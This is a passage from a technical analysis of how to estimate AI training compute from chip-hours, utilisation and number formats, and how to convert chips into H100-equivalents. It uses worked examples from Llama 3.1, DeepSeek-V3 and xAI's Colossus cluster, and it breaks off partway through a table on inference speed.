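- Meta's first 65-billion-parameter LLaMA (2023) was at 49%. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* worked this out from Meta's statement that each of 2,048 A100s processed around 380 tokens a second.
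- Llama 3.1 405B (2024) was at 43% on 8,192 H100s, 41% on 16,384, and 38% in the stage with texts of 131,072 tokens.
- Beam (2026) was at 21% in steady pretraining and lower in its later stages.

Utilization shows no clear upward trend. Software has improved, but newer chips have higher peak rates that are harder to reach, clusters have grown, and mixture-of-experts models need more communication between chips. Epoch AI now considers 30–50% typical for large runs, while Erben and colleagues use a wider range of 20–60%. If only the chip-hours and the correct peak rate are known, the wider range makes the highest FLOP estimate three times the lowest.

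Developers also tend to quote the MFU of steady training, when nothing is broken. Applying that figure to all the reserved hours overestimates the compute, because it counts hours lost to failures as training time.

### Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3

Meta and DeepSeek have both published enough detail to work out training FLOP from the model's design, so anyone can combine that figure with the chip-hours to calculate utilisation.

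Meta's model card, which Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. An H100 at its 16-bit peak does 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so 30.84 million hours at that rate would total 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP. Meta reports 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or 35% of that total.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token:

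6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The H800 has the same 16-bit peak as the H100, but its connections to neighbouring chips are slower (400 GB per second instead of 900). At that peak, the 2.664 million hours would supply 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the implied utilisation is again 35%.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | H100 | H800 |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million | 2.664 million |
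| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| FLOP from 6ND | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| FLOP the chips could have done at 16-bit peak | 1.10 × 10^26 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| Implied utilisation, 16-bit peak | 35% | 35% |
| Implied utilisation, 8-bit peak | not applicable | 17% |
| MFU the developer measured | 38–43% | 39% or 44% |

Both companies measured an MFU higher than 35%. DeepSeek's values are higher because they include attention arithmetic, which 6ND leaves out. Its two MFU values differ by 4.8 percentage points, which is half of the attention arithmetic. Subtracting the other half from the lower value gives 34%, almost exactly the MFU calculated from the chip-hours.

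For Llama, attention explains only part of the difference. The detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which includes attention, raises the implied utilisation to 37%. Lost time could explain the rest, since 90% of Meta's measured 41% is also 37%. This match is probably partly a coincidence, because Meta's 90% is a lower bound, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that GPU failures reduced the run's utilisation by only about 1%. The model card's total GPU time may also include fine-tuning as well as pretraining.

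The larger complication is the number format. Meta trained Llama in 16-bit precision, while DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplications in 8-bit, including all three that each layer of weights needs (one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass). DeepSeek kept a few sensitive parts, such as attention and the output step, in higher precision. The H800's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak, and DeepSeek's utilisation was 17% of the 8-bit peak.

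DeepSeek's run mixed 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, so neither 35% nor 17% is quite right as its utilisation. Attention was about an eighth of the arithmetic in DeepSeek's lower MFU figure. Measuring attention against the 16-bit peak and everything else against the 8-bit peak gives a utilisation of roughly 22%.

High utilization was harder to reach on DeepSeek's run than on Meta's, so it would be unfair to conclude that DeepSeek's engineers were half as good. An 8-bit run has to move data twice as fast to keep the arithmetic circuits busy, and the H800's connections are deliberately slow. DeepSeek also had to do extra work to keep 8-bit training accurate, such as copying partial sums out of the Tensor Cores to add them up more precisely. Each H800 still did useful arithmetic at about the same speed as one of Meta's H100s, which is a fairly good result for the weaker chip.

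*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 and Llama by raw GPU-hours, 2.788 million for all of DeepSeek-V3's training against 30.84 million, and treats the gap as evidence that better algorithms can improve models without more compute. The ratio of hours happens to be nearly the same as the ratio of FLOP. Llama took about 11.6 times as many FLOP and chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. Almost all of the difference in FLOP comes from Llama having 11 times as many active parameters. But the match between the ratios depends on DeepSeek's choice of number format. In 16-bit, its run would probably have taken more hours for the same number of FLOP, making the ratio of hours smaller.

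### Multiplying hours by a guess

An outsider who knew only the chip-hours of these two runs could estimate their compute fairly well by assuming 40% of the 16-bit peak. The estimates would be 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, both about 15% too high.

Now suppose the outsider also learned that DeepSeek trained in 8-bit, and so used 40% of the 8-bit peak. The estimate would become much less accurate, at 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2.3 times the true figure.

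A utilisation figure should be multiplied only by the peak rate it was measured against. DeepSeek's training speed of about 340 trillion FLOP/s per chip is 35% of the 16-bit peak or 17% of the 8-bit peak, and either pair gives the right total. Developers who quote a model FLOP utilisation (MFU) should name the peak they divided by, as both Meta and DeepSeek did. The usual figure of 40% comes mostly from 16-bit runs. Applying it to an 8-bit peak assumes that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the speed of a whole training run, and DeepSeek's figures are some evidence that it doesn't.

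Utilization could affect whether a training run reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At 40% of the 8-bit peak, 3.5 million H100-hours yield 10^25 FLOP. At DeepSeek's 17%, the same number of hours yields 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold.

Utilisation can differ within one family of models, even when the format is known. Meta's model card gives 7.0 million H100-hours for the 70B version of Llama 3.1 and 1.46 million for the 8B version. If Meta trained both on about as much text as the 405B model, the implied utilisation was only 26% for the 70B model and 14% for the 8B model. Counting attention would add no more than a few percentage points. It's not obvious why these figures are so low, but the reported hours may include work besides the final training run. Assuming 40% utilisation for the 8B model would overstate its FLOP almost threefold.

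Apertus-70B, an open model from Switzerland, has a utilization closer to the usual range. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists about 15 trillion training tokens and 6 million hours on H200s, which have the same peak rate as H100s but more memory. These figures imply that the chips ran at about 30% of their peak rate.

The same table lists gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with 2.1 million H100-hours, about 5 billion active parameters and no token count. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, those hours would give 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. With so few active parameters, pretraining would need 100 trillion tokens to use that much compute, nearly seven times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. OpenAI may have used that much text, but it seems more likely that utilisation was far below 40%, or that a good part of the hours went into reinforcement learning.

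### How well the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 models from Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough information to use both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with an uncertainty of ±0.68, and the regression had an R² of 0.897 (1 would be a perfect fit). They cite earlier work by Epoch AI, which found that the methods differ by at most a factor of two, even when some inputs are guesses.

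The R² is less informative than it looks, because two methods can disagree by a factor of two on every model and still correlate strongly when the models differ in size by factors of hundreds or thousands. The 1.4 figure is more useful for judging whether a single model is above or below a threshold.

The two methods are also not always independent. A developer that reports its MFU has used the model's parameter count to calculate it, so multiplying the chip-hours by that MFU mostly gives back the developer's own operation count. With Meta's 41%, for example, the Llama hours give 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 11% more than the detailed count. Comparing the two figures is a check on lost time and on the reported hours, but it would not reveal an error in the parameter count, which affects both. Using a utilisation from another source, such as similar runs on the same chips, gives a more independent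 check but adds uncertainty.

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers make both estimates and take the harmonic mean. For two estimates a and b, this is

2ab / (a + b)

The harmonic mean is at or below the ordinary average, and closer to the smaller estimate. If the count gave 7 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware gave 1.4 × 10^25, the harmonic mean would be 9.3 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold, while the ordinary average would be just above it at 1.05 × 10^25.

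They call the result more robust, and it does limit the damage when one estimate is far too high. But it doesn't when one is far too low, and a developer who wants to stay under a threshold has a reason to produce such an estimate. The advice also fits poorly with another of their recommendations. When a developer runs jobs in different number formats on the same chips and can't separate them in the logs, they recommend that it use the peak rate of the shortest format, because they consider overestimating the safer error. The choice of average makes little difference for most models, which are nowhere near a threshold.

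### Logs, money and energy

An advantage of chip-hours is that large developers already track them, because compute is expensive. Erben and colleagues consider both kinds of estimate easy to make internally. Complete logs for each chip would be unwieldy, since a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators accept summaries giving the average number of GPUs, the utilisation and the total running time.

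When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can use its billing records to confirm how many chips the developer had and for how long. This gives an upper limit on training compute, because the developer may have used some of the chips for other work. The check is less useful when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company.

Chip-hours convert to money with one multiplication. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per H800-hour in December 2024, and Jack Clark used the same price for the H100 in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* earlier that year. At $2 an hour:

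30.84 million H100-hours × $2 = $61.7 million

That is what the chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B would cost to rent. Meta used its own chips, so it did not pay this amount. Rental prices change, and each ten-cent change in the hourly price changes the total by about $3.1 million. At the same hourly price, all of DeepSeek-V3's training, including the stages after pretraining, comes to the well-known figure of $5.576 million. DeepSeek says this excludes its earlier research and experiments.

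Estimating cost from FLOP is less certain than estimating it from chip-hours, because it requires assumptions about utilisation and number format. Clark assumed 8-bit training at 40% utilisation and got $69 million for 10^26 FLOP, then multiplied by 1.5 for bugs and cluster problems to reach $104 million. The same method gives $26 million for Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or $40 million with the 1.5 multiplier. Both are well below the $61.7 million estimated from chip-hours, mainly because Meta trained in 16-bit.

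The assumed price per GPU-hour can add more error to a cost estimate than the number of hours does. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to estimate that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, roughly 10% below the reported hours. Its cost estimate was $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's, because it assumed a much lower price per hour.

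Energy takes a few more steps. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's power by 1.82 for the rest of the server, a ratio it took from NVIDIA's eight-chip H100 machine, and by another 1.08 for cooling and other overheads in a modern data centre. That makes about 1.38 kilowatts for each H100:

30.84 million hours × 1.38 kilowatts ≈ 42 million kilowatt-hours

The chips alone account for about half. The estimate is probably somewhat too high, since it assumes that every chip drew its maximum power all the time. But it fits with what Meta saw at the data centre. By the same formula, 16,384 H100s draw about 23 megawatts, and Meta reports swings of tens of megawatts when all the chips paused or restarted together. As a further check, Erben and colleagues suggest inferring chip-hours from the electricity a developer used.

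### Where hours mislead

A number of chip-hours tells us little about training compute unless we know which chip was used. Clark calculated that 10^26 FLOP would take about 35 million hours on H100s but about 150 million on A100s, the previous generation. He assumed 8-bit training at 40% utilisation for the H100s and 16-bit at 60% for the A100s, which have no 8-bit floating-point mode. On these assumptions, a run reported as "50 million GPU-hours" could have used well over 10^26 FLOP on H100s or about a third of that on A100s. Naming the chip removes most of this ambiguity, although comparing runs on different chips still requires a conversion.

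The chip-hours needed to train a given model also depend on the size of the cluster and, slightly, on the temperature. Meta's MFU fell from 43% on 8,192 chips to 41% on 16,384, because each group of chips had less text to work on at a time. The larger cluster finished sooner but used about 5% more chip-hours per token to do the same arithmetic. Training speed also varied by 1–2% with the time of day, because the chips slowed down in the midday heat.

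Better software has a larger effect. If OpenAI had trained GPT-3 at 40% utilisation instead of about 25%, on the same chips and text, it would have needed 37% fewer chip-hours for the same model. The training run would therefore look smaller to someone measuring progress in chip-hours.

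## Converting other chips into H100-equivalents

Hours on different chips can be compared by converting them to a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the amount of hardware with the same peak speed as one H100. Counting chips alone can miss much of a change in capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google's partner Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. The newer TPUs were also faster, so the capacity shipped doubled to 2 million H100e.

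### The calculation

1. Choose a number format, such as 16-bit or 8-bit.
2. Divide the chip's peak rate in that format by the H100's peak rate in the same format.
3. Multiply by the number of chips. This gives a capacity in H100e.
4. To get a quantity of training, multiply by the hours the chips ran. This gives H100e-hours.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 A100s for 30 days (720 hours). In 16-bit, the A100's peak is 312 trillion FLOP/s and the H100's is 989 trillion:

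10,000 × 312 / 989 = 3,155 H100e

3,155 × 720 = 2.27 million H100e-hours

The second step gives the wrong answer if one chip's figure assumes sparsity and the other's doesn't. NVIDIA lists its HGX B300 server, which holds eight B300 chips, at 72 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit with sparsity, or 9 per chip. Dividing 9 by the H100's figure with sparsity, 3.96, gives 2.3 H100e, and dividing the two dense figures gives the same answer. But dividing 9 by the H100's dense figure, 1.98, gives 4.5, which is twice the correct value.

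Published comparisons sometimes mix dense and sparse figures. A table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists the 8-bit speed of the B200 as 4.5 petaFLOP/s and that of its successor, the B300, as 10 petaFLOP/s, although the two chips have the same 8-bit speed in the same kind of server. The 4.5 is a dense figure, and the 10 seems to be the B300's speed with sparsity in NVIDIA's larger GB300 systems.

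### Capacity and use

H100e measures capacity and H100e-hours measure use, like kilowatts and kilowatt-hours. A 10-day run on 100,000 H100e and a 100-day run on 10,000 H100e both use 24 million H100e-hours, so "trained on 100,000 H100e" doesn't specify training compute without a duration.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts H100e-hours of use into H100e of capacity to estimate how much hardware Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had at the end of 2024. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic was then spending on cloud computing at a rate of about $3.58 billion a year, and it assumed a price of $1.95 per H100e-hour. That buys 1.84 billion H100e-hours a year. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives a capacity of about 209,000 H100e. The 90% range is wide, from 145,000 to 298,000, because the spending and the price are both uncertain.

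This was Anthropic's capacity for all its work, including research and answering customers' queries. Multiplying it by the length of a training run would overstate the run's compute unless Anthropic used all of that capacity for the run.

An H100e-hour also differs slightly from an H100-hour, because it can come from any chip and its value depends on the number format in step 1.

### Conventions in use

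Epoch AI converts a chip into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing its dense 8-bit speed by the H100's. Google's TPUv7, for example, is about 2.3 H100e. Epoch AI uses a reference chip because people find one easier to grasp than a total of operations per second. It chose 8-bit speeds because major labs widely use 8-bit arithmetic for both training and running models.

Epoch AI's earlier estimates converted chips by their 16-bit speeds. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) did this for each company's NVIDIA chips and TPUs. An H100-equivalent figure that Epoch AI published in 2024 may therefore use a different conversion ratio from one published in 2026.

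Other analysts use total processing performance (TPP), which the US government created for its export controls on chips:

TPP = peak rate in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. For the H100, 989 × 16 and 1,979 × 8 both come to about 15,800. Multiplying by the bit length cancels the speed a chip gains from using shorter numbers, as long as halving the length exactly doubles the speed. When formats give different results, TPP is the highest of them, and it is always calculated from dense speeds. The definition is in the technical notes to 3A090, the export control list's entry for advanced chips, which Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised. TPP adds up across chips, as H100e does. On a licence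 application, an exporter gives the sum for all the chips in each item, according to the rules reproduced by CustomsMobile.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, defines one H100e as a TPP of about 15,800 and counts only chips with a TPP of at least 4,000, just below that of the A100. Read literally, this excludes the H20, the slower chip that NVIDIA made for China, which has a TPP of 2,368. The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI chip production* imply that NVIDIA sold about 1.5 million H20s up to September 2025, equivalent to about 220,000 H100e. Two totals for the world's AI chips in H100e can therefore differ because they include different chips, even if they use the same conversion method.

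Another option is to compare each chip in its fastest format, even if the formats differ. Marketing materials often do something similar, listing a new chip's 4-bit speed beside an old chip's 8-bit speed.

### Seven chips under each convention

The table below gives dense peak rates in trillions of operations per second. Most come from NVIDIA's datasheets, and the B300's 4-bit rate comes from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*. The H20's rates are calculated from its TPP, and the TPUv7's 8-bit rate is calculated from Epoch AI's ratio. The TPUv7's 16-bit rate is assumed to be half its 8-bit rate.

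| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit floating-point | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | none on Tensor Cores | none | 2,000 |
| A100 | 312 | 624 (integers only) | none | 4,992 |
| H20 | 148 | 296 | none | 2,368 |
| H100 and H200 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 15,800 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 36,000 |
| B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 54,000 |
| TPUv7 | 2,307 | 4,614 | none | 36,900 |

Dividing by the H100's figures gives these exchange rates:

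| Chip | H100e by 16-bit speed | H100e by 8-bit speed | H100e by TPP | H100e by fastest floating-point format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| H200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B200 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| B300 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| TPUv7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The H200 counts as exactly one H100 because its improvements are in memory, which none of these conventions measures.

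The 16-bit, 8-bit and TPP columns agree for five of the seven chips. On those chips, as on the H100, halving the number of bits doubles the speed, so the ratio between their speeds stays the same. Epoch AI gives this as its reason for thinking the choice of format rarely matters.

The conversion for a B200 or B300 also depends on which speed rating is used. Epoch AI notes that these chips are rated about 10% faster in NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems, which most buyers choose. It therefore counts every B200 and B300 as 2.53 H100e, compared with 2.27 using the standalone datasheet figures. Either figure is valid, but the choice changes the total for a million chips by about 250,000 H100e.

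### Where the conventions part

Older chips without a fast 8-bit mode count for half as many H100e when the comparison uses 8-bit speed instead of 16-bit speed. For these chips, Epoch AI uses the highest speed available at 8 bits or more. The V100's 16-bit speed is therefore divided by the H100's 8-bit speed, which lowers its rating from 0.13 to 0.06 H100e. Google's TPU v4 falls from 0.28 to 0.14 H100e because its peak is 275 trillion operations per second in both formats.

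The fairer ratio depends on whether the H100s would train in 16-bit or 8-bit. If they also train in 16-bit, a V100 has 0.13 of an H100's peak speed. The 8-bit ratio better reflects a V100's value to someone who would otherwise rent H100s and train in 8-bit.

The A100's 8-bit figure of 0.32 also needs caution, because its 8-bit mode supports only integers, while 8-bit training on the H100 generally uses floating-point numbers (FP8). An A100 training in 16-bit has 0.16 of the peak speed of an H100 training in FP8.

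The B300 has the opposite problem. NVIDIA made its 4-bit arithmetic 50% faster than the B200's but left the 16-bit and 8-bit floating-point speeds unchanged, so the B300 is three times as fast at 4-bit as at 8-bit floating-point. TPP uses the highest product of speed and bit length, so the faster 4-bit arithmetic alone raises the chip's rating from 2.3 to 3.4 H100e. Comparing the B300's fastest format with the H100's gives 6.8 H100e, or 7.6 with the GB300's higher rated speed.

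For training, 2.3 is the most defensible of these numbers. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Progress, compared chips mainly at 8-bit precision because leading labs used it more than 4-bit, even on chips that support both. The institute thought most training probably did not yet use 4-bit, though it expected use of the format to grow. A B300 that did train in 4-bit would benefit somewhat from the higher peak, but few developers have shown how much.

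"8-bit" can refer to integers or floating-point numbers, and NVIDIA cut the B300's integer speed to make room for faster 4-bit circuits. An eight-chip B200 server is rated at 72 quadrillion 8-bit integer operations per second, while an eight-chip B300 server is rated at 3 quadrillion. Measured by 8-bit integer speed, a B300 is equivalent to only about a tenth of an H100. Epoch AI's definition allows either kind of 8-bit number, but it counts a B300 as 2.53 H100s based on floating-point speed.

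The choice of format starts to matter with Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation, which is more than four times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. NVIDIA's preliminary specifications give each chip 4 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit, 17.5 in 8-bit, and 35 for 4-bit training. One Rubin chip is therefore 4.0 H100e by 16-bit speed, 8.8 by 8-bit speed or TPP, and 17.7 by fastest format. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that NVIDIA had recently started shipping Rubin, so anyone giving an H100e total for new hardware will soon need to state which format they used.

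For some Chinese chips, the specifications are less certain than the choice of convention. Press reports cited by Epoch AI give Cambricon's Siyuan 590 an 8-bit speed of 512 trillion operations per second, a 16-bit speed of 345 trillion, and a TPP of 4,493. These convert to 0.26, 0.35 and 0.28 H100e respectively. If the chip is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, as is usual, at least two of the three reports must be wrong. Epoch AI uses 0.26 and estimates that Cambricon sold about 110,000 of the chips in 2025, which would be 29,000 to 38,000 H100e depending on which figure is used.

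Huawei has published no 8-bit speed for its Ascend 910C, so Epoch AI assumes it is twice the 16-bit speed. For the older 910B, published 16-bit speeds range from 280 to 400 trillion FLOP/s. Epoch AI carries that range through its calculation instead of picking one value, which is probably the best an outsider can do.

### A mixed cluster, step by step

According to IFP, xAI's Colossus data centre had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200 chips in June 2025. Using Epoch AI's 8-bit ratios:

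| Chip | Number | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 150,000 | 1.00 | 150,000 |
| H200 | 50,000 | 1.00 | 50,000 |
| GB200 | 30,000 | 2.53 | 75,900 |
| All | 230,000 | | 275,900 |

The H100s and H200s supply 72% of the capacity, which fits IFP's statement that they made up over 70%.

Now suppose xAI used the whole cluster for one training run lasting 90 days, or 2,160 hours:

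275,900 × 2,160 = 596 million H100e-hours

The same run took 497 million chip-hours. The total in H100-hours is higher because the GB200s are faster than H100s. They made up 13% of the chips but 28% of the computing capacity.

H100e-hours convert to FLOP the same way as H100-hours. In 16-bit at 40% utilisation, this run would come to about 8.5 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the 5 × 10^26 estimated for Grok 4. The H100e total is the same in 16-bit because a GB200 is also 2.53 H100e at that precision. A cluster with many V100s would need a separate 16-bit total.

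Comparing each chip's fastest format instead would make each GB200 count as about 5.05 H100e. The cluster would then count as 351,500 H100e and the run as 759 million H100e-hours, 27% more, even though the hardware and running time are the same.

The sum also assumes that the developer gives each chip work in proportion to its speed. Because the chips run in sync, giving them equal shares would leave the GB200s idle part of the time, and the cluster would perform like 230,000 H100s, wasting about a sixth of its capacity. Developers can avoid this by dividing the work unevenly or by giving different chips different jobs, but the H100e total is the same either way.

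### Keeping or replacing the H100

The H100 is already an old reference chip. Epoch AI's sales estimates imply that the H100 and H200 together fell from about 60% of the AI computing capacity sold in the first quarter of 2024 to about 3% in the third quarter of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the H100 had fallen to less than 10% of NVIDIA's AI revenue, while the B300 made up most of it.

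The mix of chips already in data centres was changing more slowly. In December 2025, IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. An H100-hour was therefore still a familiar purchase for many people, even though few new H100s were being sold.

The H100 can remain a useful reference after it stops being common, just as horsepower is still used to rate engines. The main advantage of keeping it is that old figures stay comparable with new ones. For example, Dean's April 2025 forecast of 18 million H100e worldwide by the end of that year can be compared with Epoch AI's count of more than 15 million the following January without converting units. The comparison is imperfect because Dean used TPP and Epoch AI used 8-bit speeds.

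Replacing the H100 with a B300 as the reference chip would make the numbers smaller and might make them easier to picture for people who now buy B300s. In 8-bit, it would divide every total by the same factor, so growth rates and rankings would not change. The Colossus example would go from 275,900 H100e to about 121,000 B300-equivalents. During the switch, a reader who overlooked the new unit might think the cluster had lost more than half its chips. Analysts would also have to decide whether to use the standalone B300 or the faster GB300 version as the reference.

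Changing the reference chip to the newest model every year would be more harmful. A company that bought 100,000 of the latest chips each year would appear to add the same capacity every time, even though each year's chips were faster than the last. The unit would work for describing one year's purchases but would hide much of the growth between years.

The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so there is no matching H100 speed to divide by when step 1 calls for 4-bit. Dividing by the H100's 8-bit speed instead gives the 6.8 in the table. IFP used the same method with a newer reference chip, measuring computing power in B300s running in 8-bit and counting a B300 running in 4-bit as three of them. With either chip, someone must still decide whether a 4-bit operation is worth as much as an 8-bit one.

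The US government had a related problem with an older measure of computer performance, which counted millions of theoretical operations per second. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the measure had not kept up with changes in computer design and did not distinguish enough between machines built from cheap, widely available processors and specialised supercomputers. Officials replaced the formula because the problem was how it counted operations. H100e has a similar weakness with Rubin. One Rubin chip equals 3.9 B300s in 8-bit but 1.8 in 16-bit, so changing the base from the H100 to the B300 would leave the disagreement between formats as large as before.

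## Where H100-equivalents mislead: number formats, memory and measured speed

An H100-equivalent figure accurately predicts how much training a group of chips can do only if an operation is equally useful in every number format and all the chips reach about the same fraction of their peak speed. Neither condition holds exactly. The resulting errors are mostly tens of per cent for training but can exceed a factor of three for inference (running a finished model to answer requests).

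### What a low-precision operation is worth

A FLOP total counts a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, while TPP gives it a quarter of the weight. Epoch AI's FLOP totals have no multiplier for precision, and Erben and colleagues recommend counting all formats equally because, for the same number of FLOP, a model trained in 32-bit performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit. That comparison doesn't settle the question for 4-bit numbers, which can take at most 16 different values.

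One way to value low-precision operations is by the number of 16-bit operations that would have produced an equally good model. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner, Spector and colleagues (2024) fitted a formula to 465 training runs of small language models. They found that lowering the precision has much the same effect as removing some of the model's parameters. If the compute needed for an operation is proportional to its number of bits, the best precision for training under their formula is about 7 to 8 bits. They expected training below 4 bits to require models more than four times larger to make up for the lost quality.

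In tests on larger models, short formats have raised the loss only slightly. DeepSeek trained each of two test models twice, once in 16-bit and once mostly in 8-bit, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the difference in loss as less than 0.25%. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) compares 4-bit with 8-bit training for a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens. The 4-bit loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and about 1.5% higher near the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%.

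Kaplan and colleagues' law, in which loss falls with the 0.050 power of compute, gives a rough way to turn these gaps into operations:

1.0025^(1/0.050) ≈ 1.05

1.015^(1/0.050) ≈ 1.35

By this estimate, DeepSeek would need about 5% more 8-bit operations to match the 16-bit loss, so an 8-bit operation is worth about 0.95 of a 16-bit one. NVIDIA would need about 35% more 4-bit operations to match the 8-bit loss, so a 4-bit operation is worth about 0.74 of an 8-bit one. Under TPP, both values would be 0.5. Equal counting is therefore close to right for 8-bit operations, while the 4-bit value is about halfway between the two conventions. The 4-bit value could be too high, because NVIDIA trained its model on far more text than Kaplan and colleagues' law recommends, and at that point each further drop in loss takes more compute than the law predicts.

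Describing a run as "4-bit" is not specific enough, because some 4-bit formats need more training than others to produce an equally good model. NVIDIA also tried MXFP4, a competing format in which larger groups of numbers share a scaling factor. MXFP4 needed 36% more training text than NVIDIA's own 4-bit format to reach the same loss, so its operation count would be 36% higher.

Erben and colleagues make one exception to equal counting, for BitNet, a model design that stores each weight in about one bit and replaces multiplications with additions. They suggest its count could be as low as 0.16ND instead of 6ND, because a BitNet operation uses 0.20 picojoules of energy and a 16-bit multiply-add uses 7.66. But replacing a multiplication and an addition with a single addition can only halve the number of operations. The rest of the reduction comes from BitNet's lower energy use, and their rule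 makes no such adjustment for 8-bit or 4-bit training. With the full reduction, a run of 10^26 FLOP would count as only 2.6 × 10^24.

The value of 4-bit operations may not matter much for totals until more developers train with them. Earlier number formats took three to four years to become widespread, according to Epoch AI. Chips with fast 4-bit arithmetic began shipping in large numbers around the start of 2025, so the same pace would put widespread use around 2028.

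### How much time 8-bit training saves

Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles an H100's peak rate but less than doubles training speed. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports results for the same models in both formats on one of NVIDIA's own clusters. Utilisation is given as a percentage of each format's own peak, so the speed gain is twice the ratio of 8-bit to 16-bit utilisation.

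| Model | H100s | Utilisation, 16-bit | Utilisation, 8-bit | Speed gain from 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 128 | 54% | 39.5% | 1.46 |
| Llama 3 405B | 576 to 2,304 | 54% | 43% | 1.59 |
| Llama 3 70B | 64 | 54.5% | 38.1% | 1.40 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2,048 | 53.7% | 35.5% | 1.32 |

The energy figures for GPT-3 fit this well. Each training token took 3.63 joules in 16-bit and 2.46 in 8-bit, a ratio of 1.48.

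This changes the conversion rate for older chips. By peak rates, an A100 training in 16-bit is worth 0.16 of an H100 training in 8-bit. But if both chips reach the same utilisation in 16-bit, and switching to 8-bit speeds up the H100 by a factor of 1.46 instead of 2, the A100 is worth 0.22 of the H100. Comparing peak rates would then undervalue a cluster of A100s by about a quarter.

The H100's measured speed also rose as NVIDIA improved its software. Between January and December 2024, utilisation for the GPT-3 benchmark rose from 34% to 54% in 16-bit and from 29.5% to 39.5% in 8-bit. By the end of the year, the same chips trained the model more than 50% faster in 16-bit. A unit based on measured speed would therefore have to specify a software version as well as a chip, which is a good reason to keep the basic definition of H100e tied to peak rates.

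### When moving data sets the speed

A chip can only work on numbers that have arrived from its memory. The roofline model estimates its speed by treating either arithmetic or data movement as the bottleneck. If a chip can do both at once, the time for a task is the larger of

operations / peak rate

and

bytes moved / memory bandwidth

where memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second the chip can read or write. The name comes from the graph of speed against operations per byte, which slopes up until it reaches the peak rate and then stays flat, like a roof.

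A model with 10 billion parameters stored in 8-bit has 10 GB of weights. To generate one token, an H100 must read all the weights from memory, which takes 2.99 milliseconds at 3.35 TB per second. The arithmetic is two operations per weight, or 20 billion in total, and takes only 0.01 milliseconds at the 8-bit peak, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time.

Serving many users at once makes better use of the chip, because the chip can read each weight once and use it for everyone's next token. With 100 users, the arithmetic takes 1 millisecond and reading the weights still takes 2.99 milliseconds, so the other 99 tokens add no time. Arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 300 tokens per step.

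NVIDIA's H20 has 0.15 of the H100's arithmetic but can read 4 TB per second from memory, about 19% more than the H100. The same 10-billion-parameter model gives these times:

| Tokens processed together | Time on an H100 | Time on an H20 | One H20 is worth |
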